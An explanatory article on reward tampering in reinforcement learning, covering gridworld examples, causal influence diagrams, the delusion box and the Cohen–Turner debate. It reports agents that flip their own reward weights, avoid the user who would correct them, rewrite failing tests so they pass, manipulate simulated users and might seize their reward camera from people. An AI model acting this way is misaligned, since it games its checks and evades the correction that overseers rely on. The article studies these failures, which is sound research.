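# Reward tampering: how an agent can change the record of its own objective

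## Agents, rewards and diagrams of cause and effect

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent interferes with the process that measures its performance. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward, which measures how well it is doing. The reward comes from a physical system of sensors, a scoring program, computer memory and often a person who gives a judgement. If the agent can affect any of these, it may get a higher reward by changing them than by doing its task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that agents at the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, but they expected the problem to become more common as agents improved.

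Suppose an assistant answers one user's questions. The user rates each answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a program stores the ratings in a file, and training makes the assistant more likely to produce whatever earned a thumbs-up. The assistant can raise its ratings by giving better answers. If it has write access to the file, it can also change thumbs-down entries to thumbs-up. Or it can influence the user, who may become easier to please. The recorded ratings go up in all three cases, and they are all that the training procedure receives.

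Companies do train on ratings of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably contributed, since users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. Flattering users in this way is milder than changing them. However, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that models trained on ratings from simulated users learned to manipulate those users.

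### States, actions and rewards

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook gives the standard account of reinforcement learning and sets out the basic parts in its opening chapter, *Introduction*. Time runs in steps. At step t, the agent is in a state Sₜ, a description of the situation, and takes an action Aₜ. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, then moves to a new state. Each state comes with a reward Rₜ, a single number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. For the assistant, the state is the conversation so far and whatever else matters about the user and the computer, the action is the next answer, and the reward could be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down.

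If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process. The agent's objective is the expected value of the sum R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ, where m is the last step.

It matters that the agent maximises the sum of its rewards and not just the next one. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. Each can earns +1, recharging earns 0, and if the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, at a reward of −3. Suppose that a search brings in two cans, but that a search on a low battery ends in a rescue half the time. The average reward for searching on a low battery is then ½ × 2 − ½ × 3 = −0.5. Recharging has a higher reward and also leaves the robot with a full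 battery for the next search. The best policy therefore recharges when the battery is low, even though being charged has no reward of its own.

A full battery is an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with whatever the agent is optimising. Everitt and colleagues define the term causally. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn increases the agent's reward. The definition doesn't require the agent to understand this connection. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether exploiting it takes advanced causal reasoning or whether trial and error is enough.

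Sutton and Barto place the calculation of the reward outside the agent because that calculation defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This assumption is safe for a chess program whose only actions are moves on a board, because no sequence of moves alters what counts as checkmate. It is false for an assistant with write access to its own ratings. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call an agent "embedded" if it is part of the world it acts on. Such an agent is made of the same physical material as its reward process and can in principle act on that process. They contrast this with a man playing a video game, who touches the game only through the controller and sees it only through the screen.

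### Intended reward and observed reward

An agent's reward is a number, and the reward process is everything that helps produce it. Even the score in a board game has to come from somewhere, "such as a sensor or a set of transistors" (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*). The process normally contains an implemented reward function, which is a program or trained model that turns information about the world into a reward, and the sensors that supply the information. Often it also contains some way for people to correct the function later.

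Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of an agent whose designers want it to put an apricot on a plate. A person watches the plate and, on seeing an apricot, presses a button that sends the agent its reward. The designers intended the agent to earn the reward only by supplying an apricot, but a capable agent might instead fool the person with a fake one, take control of the button, change what pressing it does, or take over its own input channel. As long as the agent can't do any of these things, it gets the reward only when it supplies an apricot, so its behaviour doesn't show whether it is trying to produce apricots or rewards.

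Some notation helps to keep the two apart. Write R(S; Θ) for the reward that a reward function gives in state S. Here Θ (theta) stands for the parameters of the function, that is, the settings that determine which states score well. Everitt and colleagues use two versions of Θ:

- Θ* is the setting that the designers would want. The intended reward at step t is R(Sₜ; Θ*).
- Θₜ is the setting that the machinery actually has at step t. The observed reward, the one that reaches the agent, is R(Sₜ; Θₜ).

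Suppose an assistant's reward is the number of the user's problems it has solved, multiplied by a weight stored in memory, and the intended weight is 1. With three problems solved, the intended reward is 3. If the stored weight becomes 10, the observed reward is 30, even though the number of solved problems is still three.

Θₜ has a time index because it can change, sometimes for the better. The function may start out wrong because of a bug, or because a model trained on human judgements hasn't seen enough of them, and a correction by the user then brings Θₜ closer to Θ*. Honest corrections and tampering therefore change the same variable, which is a large part of why tampering is hard to define. The formula also assumes that the function receives the true state. The fake apricot leaves the function unchanged but gives it false input, so covering that case requires another variable for what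 the sensors report.

### Causal influence diagrams

Whether an agent has a reason to interfere with Θₜ depends on what can affect what, which researchers map with causal influence diagrams. Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used them instead to predict the behaviour of a system trained to maximise an objective. More recently, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, used causal influence diagrams to state the problem of getting an AI system to report its beliefs honestly.

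A diagram has three kinds of node. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the quantities whose sum it maximises, and circles are everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a square means the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it decides. The arrows never form a loop. Each circle and diamond has a probability distribution that depends on the nodes with arrows into it, and the agent's policy determines its decisions.

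Here is the diagram that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use for a task with two actions. Put three circles in a row for the states S₁, S₂ and S₃, and three more above them for the reward parameters Θ₁, Θ₂ and Θ₃. Add one circle for Θ*, two squares for the actions A₁ and A₂, and three diamonds for the rewards R₁, R₂ and R₃. Then draw the arrows:

- Each state and the action taken in it point to the next state, so S₂ has arrows from S₁ and A₁.
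- Each reward has an arrow from the state and an arrow from the parameters at the same step, so R₂ has arrows from S₂ and Θ₂.
- Each new setting of the parameters has arrows from the old setting, from Θ*, and from the previous state and action. The arrow from Θ* is there because users correct the function towards what they want.
- A dotted arrow runs from each state to the action that the agent takes in it.

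The arrows leading from the first action show what it can affect. In the assistant's case, Θₜ covers the scoring program and the file it writes to, and the user's frame of mind is part of the state.

| Path | What it could mean for the assistant |
|---|---|
| A₁ → S₂ → R₂ | A good answer solves the user's problem, and the rating reflects it |
| A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃ | The benefit of that answer lasts into the next step |
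| A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ | The assistant alters the scoring program or the file, and the same state scores higher |
| A₁ → S₂ → Θ₃ → R₃ | The answer changes the user, who then corrects the scoring program differently |

People care about the states and only rarely about the parameters for their own sake, so the designers would like the agent to direct all its effort through the top two paths. But the instruction to maximise the sum of the rewards gives the agent no reason to favour those paths over the bottom two.

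### What a path shows

In these diagrams, an agent can have a reason to influence X only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows forward, runs from its action through X to the reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove this for diagrams with a single decision. Their test for an incentive starts with an agent following an optimal policy. X then responds as if the agent had made some other decision d, while the actual decision's other effects stay the same. U is the total reward without this change, and U(X_d) is the total reward with it. The agent has an incentive to control X if, under every optimal policy, some d makes the expected value of U(X_d) differ from that of U.

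With this definition, one half of the proof is short. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X takes the same value whatever d is, so the total reward doesn't change. If no path leads from X to the reward, then a change in X doesn't affect the reward. In both cases the two expected values are equal, so there is no incentive.

The other half is weaker than it may look. When a path does exist, one can always choose the probabilities behind the diagram so that the incentive is real. Other probabilities may make it vanish, because an arrow only means that one thing *can* depend on another. If the assistant's user gives top marks to every answer, the path through Θ₂ is still in the diagram and the assistant gains nothing by using it. This is why Everitt and colleagues insist that a diagram can rule instrumental goals out but can never establish them. (The two-step task has two decisions,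 but one can treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, or hold the policy for A₂ fixed while looking at A₁.)

If every path from a node to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that node is to make it more informative. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, an Alignment Forum post, gives the example of Mr Jones, who wants green grass. He would like to control the weather, since it affects the grass directly, but he has no instrumental goal to change it because none of his actions reach it. The weather forecast affects the grass only through what he decides to do about it, so all he could want from the forecast is accuracy. Several of the designs meant to prevent tampering depend on this principle.

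Redrawing a diagram can also show the effect of a design change. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may have a reason to shift the opinions. For instance, an agitated user's clicks may be easier to predict. Suppose the designers instead base the reward on clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The new diagram then has no path from the posts through the changed opinions to the reward. But this only works if the model accurately predicts what the original user would click on and hasn't been influenced by the effects of earlier posts.

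The method has limitations. It doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, so weak and strong incentives look the same in a diagram. It also handles causal relationships that change over time poorly. Most importantly, somebody has to know which arrows to draw, and a conclusion that rests on a missing arrow is only as good as the reason for leaving it out. For example, no arrow enters Θ* in the two-step diagram, so the agent has no incentive to influence what its designers or users want. But this follows only from the assumption that the agent can't influence it, which is plausible for a robot that collects cans and much less so for an assistant that talks to its user every day.

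## What reward tampering is and where it can happen

User corrections, tampering and accidents such as hardware faults can all change the reward parameters Θₜ. In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues distinguish the three by what initiated the change. They add that a tampering agent changes its objective to match the world, when an agent would normally do the reverse. For instance, an image classifier could get a perfect score by labelling every picture correctly, or by changing its objective so that every label counts as correct.

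The 2021 version has a more exact definition. Designers expect the implemented reward function to match the intended one only under certain conditions, for example that only the user edits the scoring program and that the user gets the chance to fix mistakes in it. An agent tampers with its reward function if it makes those conditions fail. Formally, the conditions are a set of state-action pairs, and the agent tampers when it takes an action in a state where that pair is outside the set.

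The paper's running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step,

observed reward = (diamond weight × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock weight × rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the intended reward weights are 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The program initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent passes over the user's square, the user sets both weights correctly. Two other squares hold the weights, and stepping on one flips that weight between −1 and 1. The designers want the agent not to avoid the user's square and not to step on the weights.

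Suppose the grid holds one diamond and two rocks. An agent that keeps to the conditions does best by delivering only the diamond, which makes both the observed and the intended reward 1. An agent that only maximises observed reward sets both weights to 1 and delivers everything. It then observes a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

A standard Markov decision process does not distinguish the second agent's tampering from good play. The state in which all three objects are in the goal area and both weights are 1 has a reward of 3. The same states, actions and rewards could describe a video game in which the two squares are power-ups and stepping on them is good play. It is tampering only because the designers regard those squares as the record of the objective and not as part of the task. Everitt and colleagues accept that someone therefore has to specify which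 part of the world is the reward function, and under what conditions it should be correct, before anyone can say whether an agent has tampered with it. *REALab* (2020), which describes a platform for simulating the problem, also calls tampering "tricky to define precisely" even though particular cases seem clear.

### From a preference to a stored number

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, point out that any task specification has a physical form, such as a reward function on a computer or preferences in someone's head. When a system learns from human feedback, the objective goes through several such forms. A person has a preference and reports a judgement, such as a rating. A reward model is then trained on many such judgements to predict them, or a programmer writes the scoring code by hand. The model or code takes in sensor data, computes a number and writes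 it to memory. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, list the feedback, the observation, the code and the memory register as parts that an agent might interfere with. The preference itself is a fifth such part.

| Link | What tampering changes | What stays intact |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | What the person wants | The later links, which now carry the new preference accurately |
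| Reported judgement | What the person says, clicks or writes | What the person wants |
| Reward model or code | How the program scores what it receives | The preference and the judgements already on file |
| Sensor input | What the program receives about the world | The preference, the judgements and the program |
| Stored number | The score, after the program has computed it | Everything earlier in the chain |

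(Strictly speaking the sensor data come from the world and not from the person, so the chain has a side branch.)

At the lowest level, an agent can tamper with the stored reward. REALab represents this number in its simulated world as a physical property of blocks, which serve as registers. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes a task with two such blocks. If the agent pushes or throws the "offset" block, the feedback at the next step is wrong, and if it moves the "base" block, all later feedback is wrong. The function that computed the score hasn't changed, so an engineer could run it again and see that the result differs from the stored number.

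To show tampering with sensor input, Everitt and colleagues change their grid so that the agent and the reward function share a camera that sees only four squares. The reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Each visit to a special square adds a fake diamond to the view, as if the agent had taped a small picture to the lens. The agent gets the most observed reward by covering the whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The function still correctly counts the diamonds in its view, even though they are fake. The 2019 version gives a hypothetical factory example, in which a robot sticks up coloured tape until a neural network registers every box as delivered. Real neural networks can have this weakness. Pieces of tape on a stop sign have caused a traffic-sign classifier to report a speed limit of 45.

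An agent might be able to tamper with the reward program itself as well as its inputs, even though most tasks give it no obvious way to edit code. For example, the video game Super Mario World contains a flaw that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent with only the game's controls could in theory program itself a higher score. Leike and colleagues cite this case but admit that the examples of tampering they knew of in 2018 were somewhat contrived. If an agent did change the program, the designers would still have the human judgements and could train or write the reward function again.

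They lose that option if the judgements are wrong too. In one experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, people judged whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the object. A reward model trained on those judgements can fit its data perfectly and still reward hovering. The evaluators still wanted a grasp, however, and would presumably have changed their answers if they had seen the scene from the side. An agent could also get a false judgement by putting pressure on the evaluator. Amodei and colleagues worry that having a person in the reward loop gives the agent an incentive to coerce or harm that person, who might then approve something they know is bad.

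As an example of tampering at the top of the chain, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a system that directs traffic and earns reward for satisfying its users. It can give useful directions, but it can also nudge people towards destinations that are easier to reach, and so satisfy them more often. In the second case, the users honestly report that they got where they wanted to go, and no component fails.

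This makes preferences different from the other four links. If an agent tampers with hardware, asking the person would show that the reward is wrong, because they still want what they wanted before. That check can fail once an agent has changed the person's preferences, because they may sincerely agree with the high reward and no longer hold the original preference by which it was wrong.

### Gaming or tampering?

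Leike and colleagues divide reward hacking into reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a misspecification in the reward function, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. They separate the two because the remedies may differ. A more accurate reward model would in principle end gaming, but it wouldn't help if the agent could bypass or replace the model, so tampering might require more secure software, hardware and feedback. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) also argues for different remedies: better specification for ordinary reward hacking, and systems in which the agent can't come to control its reward signal for tampering.

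An agent steering a boat in the game Coast Runners provides a clear example of gaming. Its designers wanted the boat to finish a race quickly, and gave the agent extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks over and over. The game registered each hit correctly and awarded the points the designers had assigned, so the fault was entirely in what they had chosen to reward.

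A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. Everitt and colleagues class this as input tampering. They assume that the reward function's input normally bears some relationship to the features of the world that matter for the task, and that designers expect this relationship to vary within limits. For example, if the agent and the reward function share a camera, designers expect the view to change when the agent turns its head. Tampering means pushing the relationship beyond those limits. The researchers say an agent that gets undeserved reward by visiting states the function scores too highly, without influencing the relationship, is only gaming the reward. So the car seems to have tampered if it did something to trigger the bug, but only gamed the reward if it found a street where the receiver always reports the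 wrong address.

A camera still works correctly when a picture is held in front of it, so its observation is accurate when judged against the full state of the world, which includes the picture. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering by the features that matter for the task, such as whether there are diamonds in the goal area. The picture counts as input tampering under this definition because it misrepresents those features.

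The hovering hand has the same structure, and researchers have classified it differently. The 2019 version of Everitt and colleagues' paper lists it as input tampering. Krakovna and colleagues attribute it to a reward model that went wrong because of inaccurate human feedback, and discuss tampering separately. The example also fits feedback tampering, since the hand's position influenced the judgements from which the model learned. Everitt and colleagues don't treat the categories as exclusive, and call input tampering a kind of gaming in which a tampered input fools the reward function.

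Suppose a coding agent's reward is the share of a program's tests that pass. If the agent writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, it games the reward, because the tests run as written but check too little. If it deletes the failing tests or rewrites them so that they always pass, as trained language models have done in experiments, it tampers, because it changes the reward function. However, the same edit could be legitimate if the user had asked the agent to update outdated tests to match a new specification. Identifying tampering therefore requires knowing which files the agent was allowed to change, as well as which lines it changed.

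The hardest case may be an agent that avoids the person who would correct it. On the grid, an agent that walks around the user leaves the reward function unchanged. Amodei and colleagues give a similar example of a cleaning robot that hides when people are around so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess, and they call this gaming the reward function. Everitt and colleagues count avoiding the user as tampering, because the designers assumed that the correction would arrive. This is reasonable in causal terms, because the agent's path made the later weights wrong, just as accepting the correction and then reversing it would have. But a set of permitted state-action pairs doesn't include the agent's reasons, so an agent that goes around the user because the path is shorter also breaks the condition. It isn't obvious that anyone would want to call that tampering.

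Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), question the distinction between tampering and misspecification. They argue that if the effects of tampering show up in the state, a reward function could in principle prohibit every form of it, so the distinction is "somewhat imprecise". On the grid, the designers could subtract 10 points whenever the agent stands on one of the weights. Tampering would then count as misspecification, because a more careful reward function would have penalised it.

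The argument works on the grid because the agent can flip two weights but can't change the rest of the formula, so the penalty would remain. It is weaker when the agent can replace the whole program. As Everitt and colleagues note, the original reward function can't punish the agent after the agent has replaced it. A penalty could still apply earlier, while the agent is on its way to make the change, but it would have to outweigh all the reward the new function will give afterwards. Whether a better reward function is enough therefore depends on whether there is some part of it that the agent can't change.

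Krakovna and colleagues instead treat tampering as a kind of specification gaming, their term for satisfying the letter of an objective without its intent. They trace it to a false assumption that the agent can't affect the specification. Krakovna and the other authors disagree mostly about how to sort cases, and they differ very little on the clear ones, such as the boat or a hijacked computer that awards itself a high reward.

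### Where the terms come from

The older word for reward tampering is "wireheading", which goes back to experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* that electrically stimulating certain regions of a rat's brain works as a reward. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), Olds first noticed the effect with a rat in an open field. He pressed a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current, and saw that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last one. In later tests, a rat in a chamber could press a bar to deliver the current to itself. Some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, at up to 5,000 presses an hour, according to a Macmillan textbook caption, *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

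The science-fiction writer Larry Niven based a fictional human addiction on the experiment. In his stories, which mention the rats, a "wirehead" has an implant that stimulates the brain's pleasure centres and usually dies of self-neglect. The word appeared in a 1969 novella, and according to Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020), AI researchers borrowed it from Niven's novels.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls Olds and Milner's article the original wireheading paper. He finds the rat's bar precisely analogous to the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent control its own observations, because in both cases an action raises the reward directly. He adds that the analogy can't be as precise for an agent with no reward signal. Hibbard doesn't discuss another limit of the analogy. The experimenters wired the bar to deliver current,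 so pressing it broke none of their assumptions. The rats resemble a tampering agent only if one compares the current with food and the other things a rat's reward system normally responds to.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed six sources of reward hacking, including "environmental embedding", in which an agent tampers with whatever physically computes its reward. For example, an agent playing a board game might interfere with the sensor that counts the score. They noted that people often called this failure wireheading, and they treated reward hacking as the more general problem. They thought this form was particularly difficult to avoid, because an implementation of an objective can't be perfectly faithful if some sequence of actions physically replaces it.

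The term "reward tampering" came into use two years later. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, classified the ways an agent's goals can differ from its designers' and credited the philosopher Toby Ord with the initial idea of distinguishing types of wireheading. Leike and colleagues cited that report for reward tampering and distinguished reward tampering from reward gaming. Some of them had already made this distinction in other words in 2017.

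Some papers still use an older term for reward tampering, "wireheading". *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* defines wireheading as manipulation of the process that measures reward, and classes it as a subset of reward hacking. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* gives "wireheading" as another name for the behaviour in its title. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) applies the word to agents in a door-and-key puzzle to which the experimenters added a single "tamper action". The agents, whose reward has an upper bound, solved the puzzle in 71 of 80 training runs when that action was unavailable and in 2 of 80 when it was available.

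## Why an agent that maximises reward may tamper with it

In Everitt and colleagues' grid, which again holds one diamond and two rocks, the program starts with its weights the wrong way round, at −1 for diamonds and 1 for rocks. An agent that maximises only observed reward can compare its options by the reward per step that each eventually yields. Under each option, the agent delivers whichever objects have positive weights.

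| What the agent does | Diamond weight | Rock weight | What it delivers | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user and flips the diamond weight | 1 | 1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |
| Avoids the user and leaves the weights alone | −1 | 1 | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Visits the user | 1 | −1 | One diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and flips the rock weight | −1 | −1 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

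The designers want the agent to visit the user, but doing so ranks third by observed reward. The correction lowers the agent's reward by 1 per step even if it never touches the weights, because two rocks at the wrong weights give more reward than one diamond at the right ones. So the agent has a reason to avoid the user as well as a reason to flip a weight. For the designers, an agent that only avoids the user is worse than one that flips the diamond weight, because it fills the goal area with rocks.

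How much the agent gains from tampering also depends on how many steps it has. Suppose that visiting the user and pushing the diamond into place takes 10 steps, while flipping the diamond weight and pushing in all three objects takes 30. If we ignore any reward the agent earns on the way, the honest plan yields m − 10 over m steps and the tampering plan yields 3 × (m − 30). The two plans yield the same reward over 40 steps. Over 35 steps, the honest plan yields 25 and the tampering plan 15, while over 100 steps they yield 90 and 210.

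To see which causal path produces the gain, put all three objects in the goal area and leave them there. With the initial weights, the observed reward is −1 + 2 = 1. The agent now steps on the diamond weight once and moves off, and the observed reward becomes 1 + 2 = 3. No rock or diamond has moved, and the intended reward is still −1. The whole gain of 2 therefore comes through A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. The new weight stays in place, so the agent gains another 2 at the next step through A₁ → Θ₂ → Θ₃ → R₃. This makes flipping the weight an instrumental goal. (Some redesigned agents lack this incentive because they judge their plans by the reward function they have now.)

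*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning, includes a gridworld with a tile that lets the agent modify its sensors. Every reward the agent receives from then on is the largest number the software can safely handle, about 10¹⁶, which is far more than it could earn through ordinary play.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out which kinds of agent would use a delusion box to rewrite what they observe. The box sits between the world and the agent, and at first it passes every observation on unchanged. Each time the agent acts, it also gives the box a program. The box runs that program on the incoming observation, and the agent receives only the result.

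The agents in the paper are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to suspect that the box exists. Whether the agent then uses the box depends on what it maximises.

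| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward, which is part of its observation | Sets the reward to its maximum of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, as judged from its observations, and soon | Shows itself the observations that satisfy the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Shows itself something easy to predict |
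| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments it can rule out | Doesn't use it consistently |

Let P be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent gives to there being a box, and let r̄ be the reward per step that it expects if it doesn't use one. If it programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1, it expects at least P × 1. If it leaves the box alone, it expects r̄ when there is a box and at most 1 when there isn't, which gives at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) overall. Using the box is therefore better once P > 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that averages 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure there is one, and an agent that averages 0.9 by the time it is about 91% sure. Doing better at the task raises this threshold, but it stays below certainty unless the agent already gets the maximum reward.

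The goal-seeking agent also uses the box, even though it has no reward signal, so a reward signal isn't necessary for this behaviour. Its goal is a condition on what it observes, and the value of reaching that goal halves with each step of delay. If it could fake the right observations in two steps but needed five to reach the goal without the box, it would use the box once P exceeded 2²⁻⁵, or 1/8. Hibbard responded by defining the quantity the agent maximises in terms of its model of the environment instead of its observations.

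The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception because it learns nothing from watching the output of its own program. Ring and Orseau argue this only for a version that already knows its environment, but they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. A knowledge-seeking agent is also of limited use for a task like collecting cans, because it seeks out whatever it can't yet predict.

### The box and the camera

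An agent in the real world would first have to find out that its reward can differ from how well it does its task. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would find this out and act on it. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits from the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

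The example assumes that the number on the box is correct, which sets aside the problem of choosing a good objective. The agent still has to work out what determines its reward. It might conclude that the reward equals either the number on the box or the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, but "box model" and "camera model" are easier to remember. Both models fit the agent's past data equally well as long as nothing has ever come between the box and the camera.

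The agent could test the box model against the camera model by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent writes a 1 on the paper. The box model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the camera model predicts 1. The camera reads the paper and the agent receives 1, which refutes the box model. The experiment can't come out the other way, because the reward that reaches the agent is always what the camera reads. This is the sense in which *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* concludes that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the sending of the reward itself satisfied people.

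One of the interviewers suggested that designers teach the agent the difference by putting the paper up themselves during training and pressing a button to signal that this reward doesn't count. But the agent can then explain its data by supposing that the reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone is pressing the button. This makes the camera model slightly more complicated but doesn't rule it out. Cohen would like someone to work out whether designers could make it so complicated that an agent would never consider it.

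The full argument has six premises. Four lead to the conclusion that the agent will run a test of this kind and adopt the camera model. The other two are needed for the much stronger conclusion that it will secure the camera against people.

### Does training produce an agent that pursues reward?

Cohen's argument assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. The interviewers raised an objection from the AI researcher Alex Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target", which argues that training will not necessarily produce an agent interested in where its reward comes from.

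In the training methods that Turner mainly discusses, the reward is a number that a program uses to adjust a neural network, making the computations that led to a high reward more likely to happen again. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. At that moment the network is presumably processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and bin it. Once the robot is capable enough to work out what the button does, it could take the button and press it all day. But that would train it to press the button, and less rubbish would end up in the bin. A robot that cares about binning rubbish therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

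Turner argues that training selects for everything that goes along with reward just as strongly as for reward itself, so selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that aim for it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, the same training favours reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim.

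Turner limits the objection to methods such as PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts an agent's policy directly without using a model of the world. He accepts that AIXI would tamper, so Ring and Orseau could be right about their agents and still tell us little about trained ones. The range of algorithms this limit excludes is disputed. The writer known as Gwern has argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question that asks for proofs or experiments to settle the dispute.

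Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must use the early attempts to find out what raises the score and the later ones to raise it. It can't have learned in advance what to aim for, because that changes with every game. So it has to treat some observation as evidence of what it should be doing, and it can interfere with that observation. Cohen adds that it would be strange if an agent collected far more reward than any person could but wasn't trying to collect it. He makes an exception for narrow tasks such as chess, where an agent could do very well just by trying to win.

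I find it helpful here to restate the robot in Cohen's terms.

 

In those terms, a robot that only wants the rubbish put away is so sure of the box model that it never seriously considers the camera model. Cohen makes the same point about chess, saying that "it wants to win" and "it is convinced that reward comes only from winning" describe the same agent. Both sides agree that such agents are possible, but they disagree about whether training will keep producing them as tasks become more varied and agents have to learn new goals as they go. The video-game example is a good argument that some agents must track a score, but it doesn't show that an agent which tracks scores in games will also value the number in its own reward register over the work it was doing.

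Cohen replies that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser. Donating to a sperm bank is an efficient way to have many descendants, but sperm banks haven't existed long enough for evolution to affect what people want. A training program with a model of the world could generate imaginary situations that include sperm banks, find which policies do badly in them and correct those policies before any such situation arises. He expects better algorithms to be much faster than evolution at discarding policies that fall short of maximising reward.

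Cohen and Turner predict different behaviour when an agent can get more reward without doing the task. Cohen predicts that a sufficiently advanced agent that plans far ahead will find out that its reward depends on the camera reading and try to control that reading. Turner predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that reliably chooses more reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. He would concede if a system chose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and interfered with the reward signal itself, without being instructed or specially trained to maximise reward. He is less confident than when he first made the argument, partly because language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning, which could then strengthen their existing reasoning about reward.

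An agent that seized its reward button wouldn't necessarily be seeking reward. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope has pointed out that a robot that cares about rubbish might also want control of the button, to stop people from retraining it. Once in control, a reward-seeking robot would press the button, while the other would go back to the rubbish.

The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* learned by PPO, so they fall within the scope of Turner's objection. They tampered in both small tasks, even though solving the task was the optimal policy at every setting the experimenters checked, so agents that were good at maximising reward would have solved it. This fits Turner's account of training, in which reward strengthens whatever preceded it. But it also means that an agent can tamper without having reward as its goal, if it comes across the tampering action early enough. Turner advises keeping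 the button away from an agent until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

### Why the agent would test the difference

An agent that has thought of both models still needs a reason to spend time telling them apart. Cohen's second premise is that an advanced agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information, and his fourth is that the agent gives up little by running an experiment to distinguish the models.

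Suppose the agent gets 0.6 per step, has 1,000 steps left and gives the camera model a probability of 10%. Testing the model takes five steps, in which the agent earns nothing. If the model is right, the agent holds up a 1 and earns 1 per step from then on. Otherwise it goes back to earning 0.6. It expects 600 without the test and 0.9 × 597 + 0.1 × 995, or about 637, with it. The test would raise the expected total at any probability above about 0.8%. With only 10 steps left and the same 10% probability, the test would lower the expected total from 6 to 3.2.

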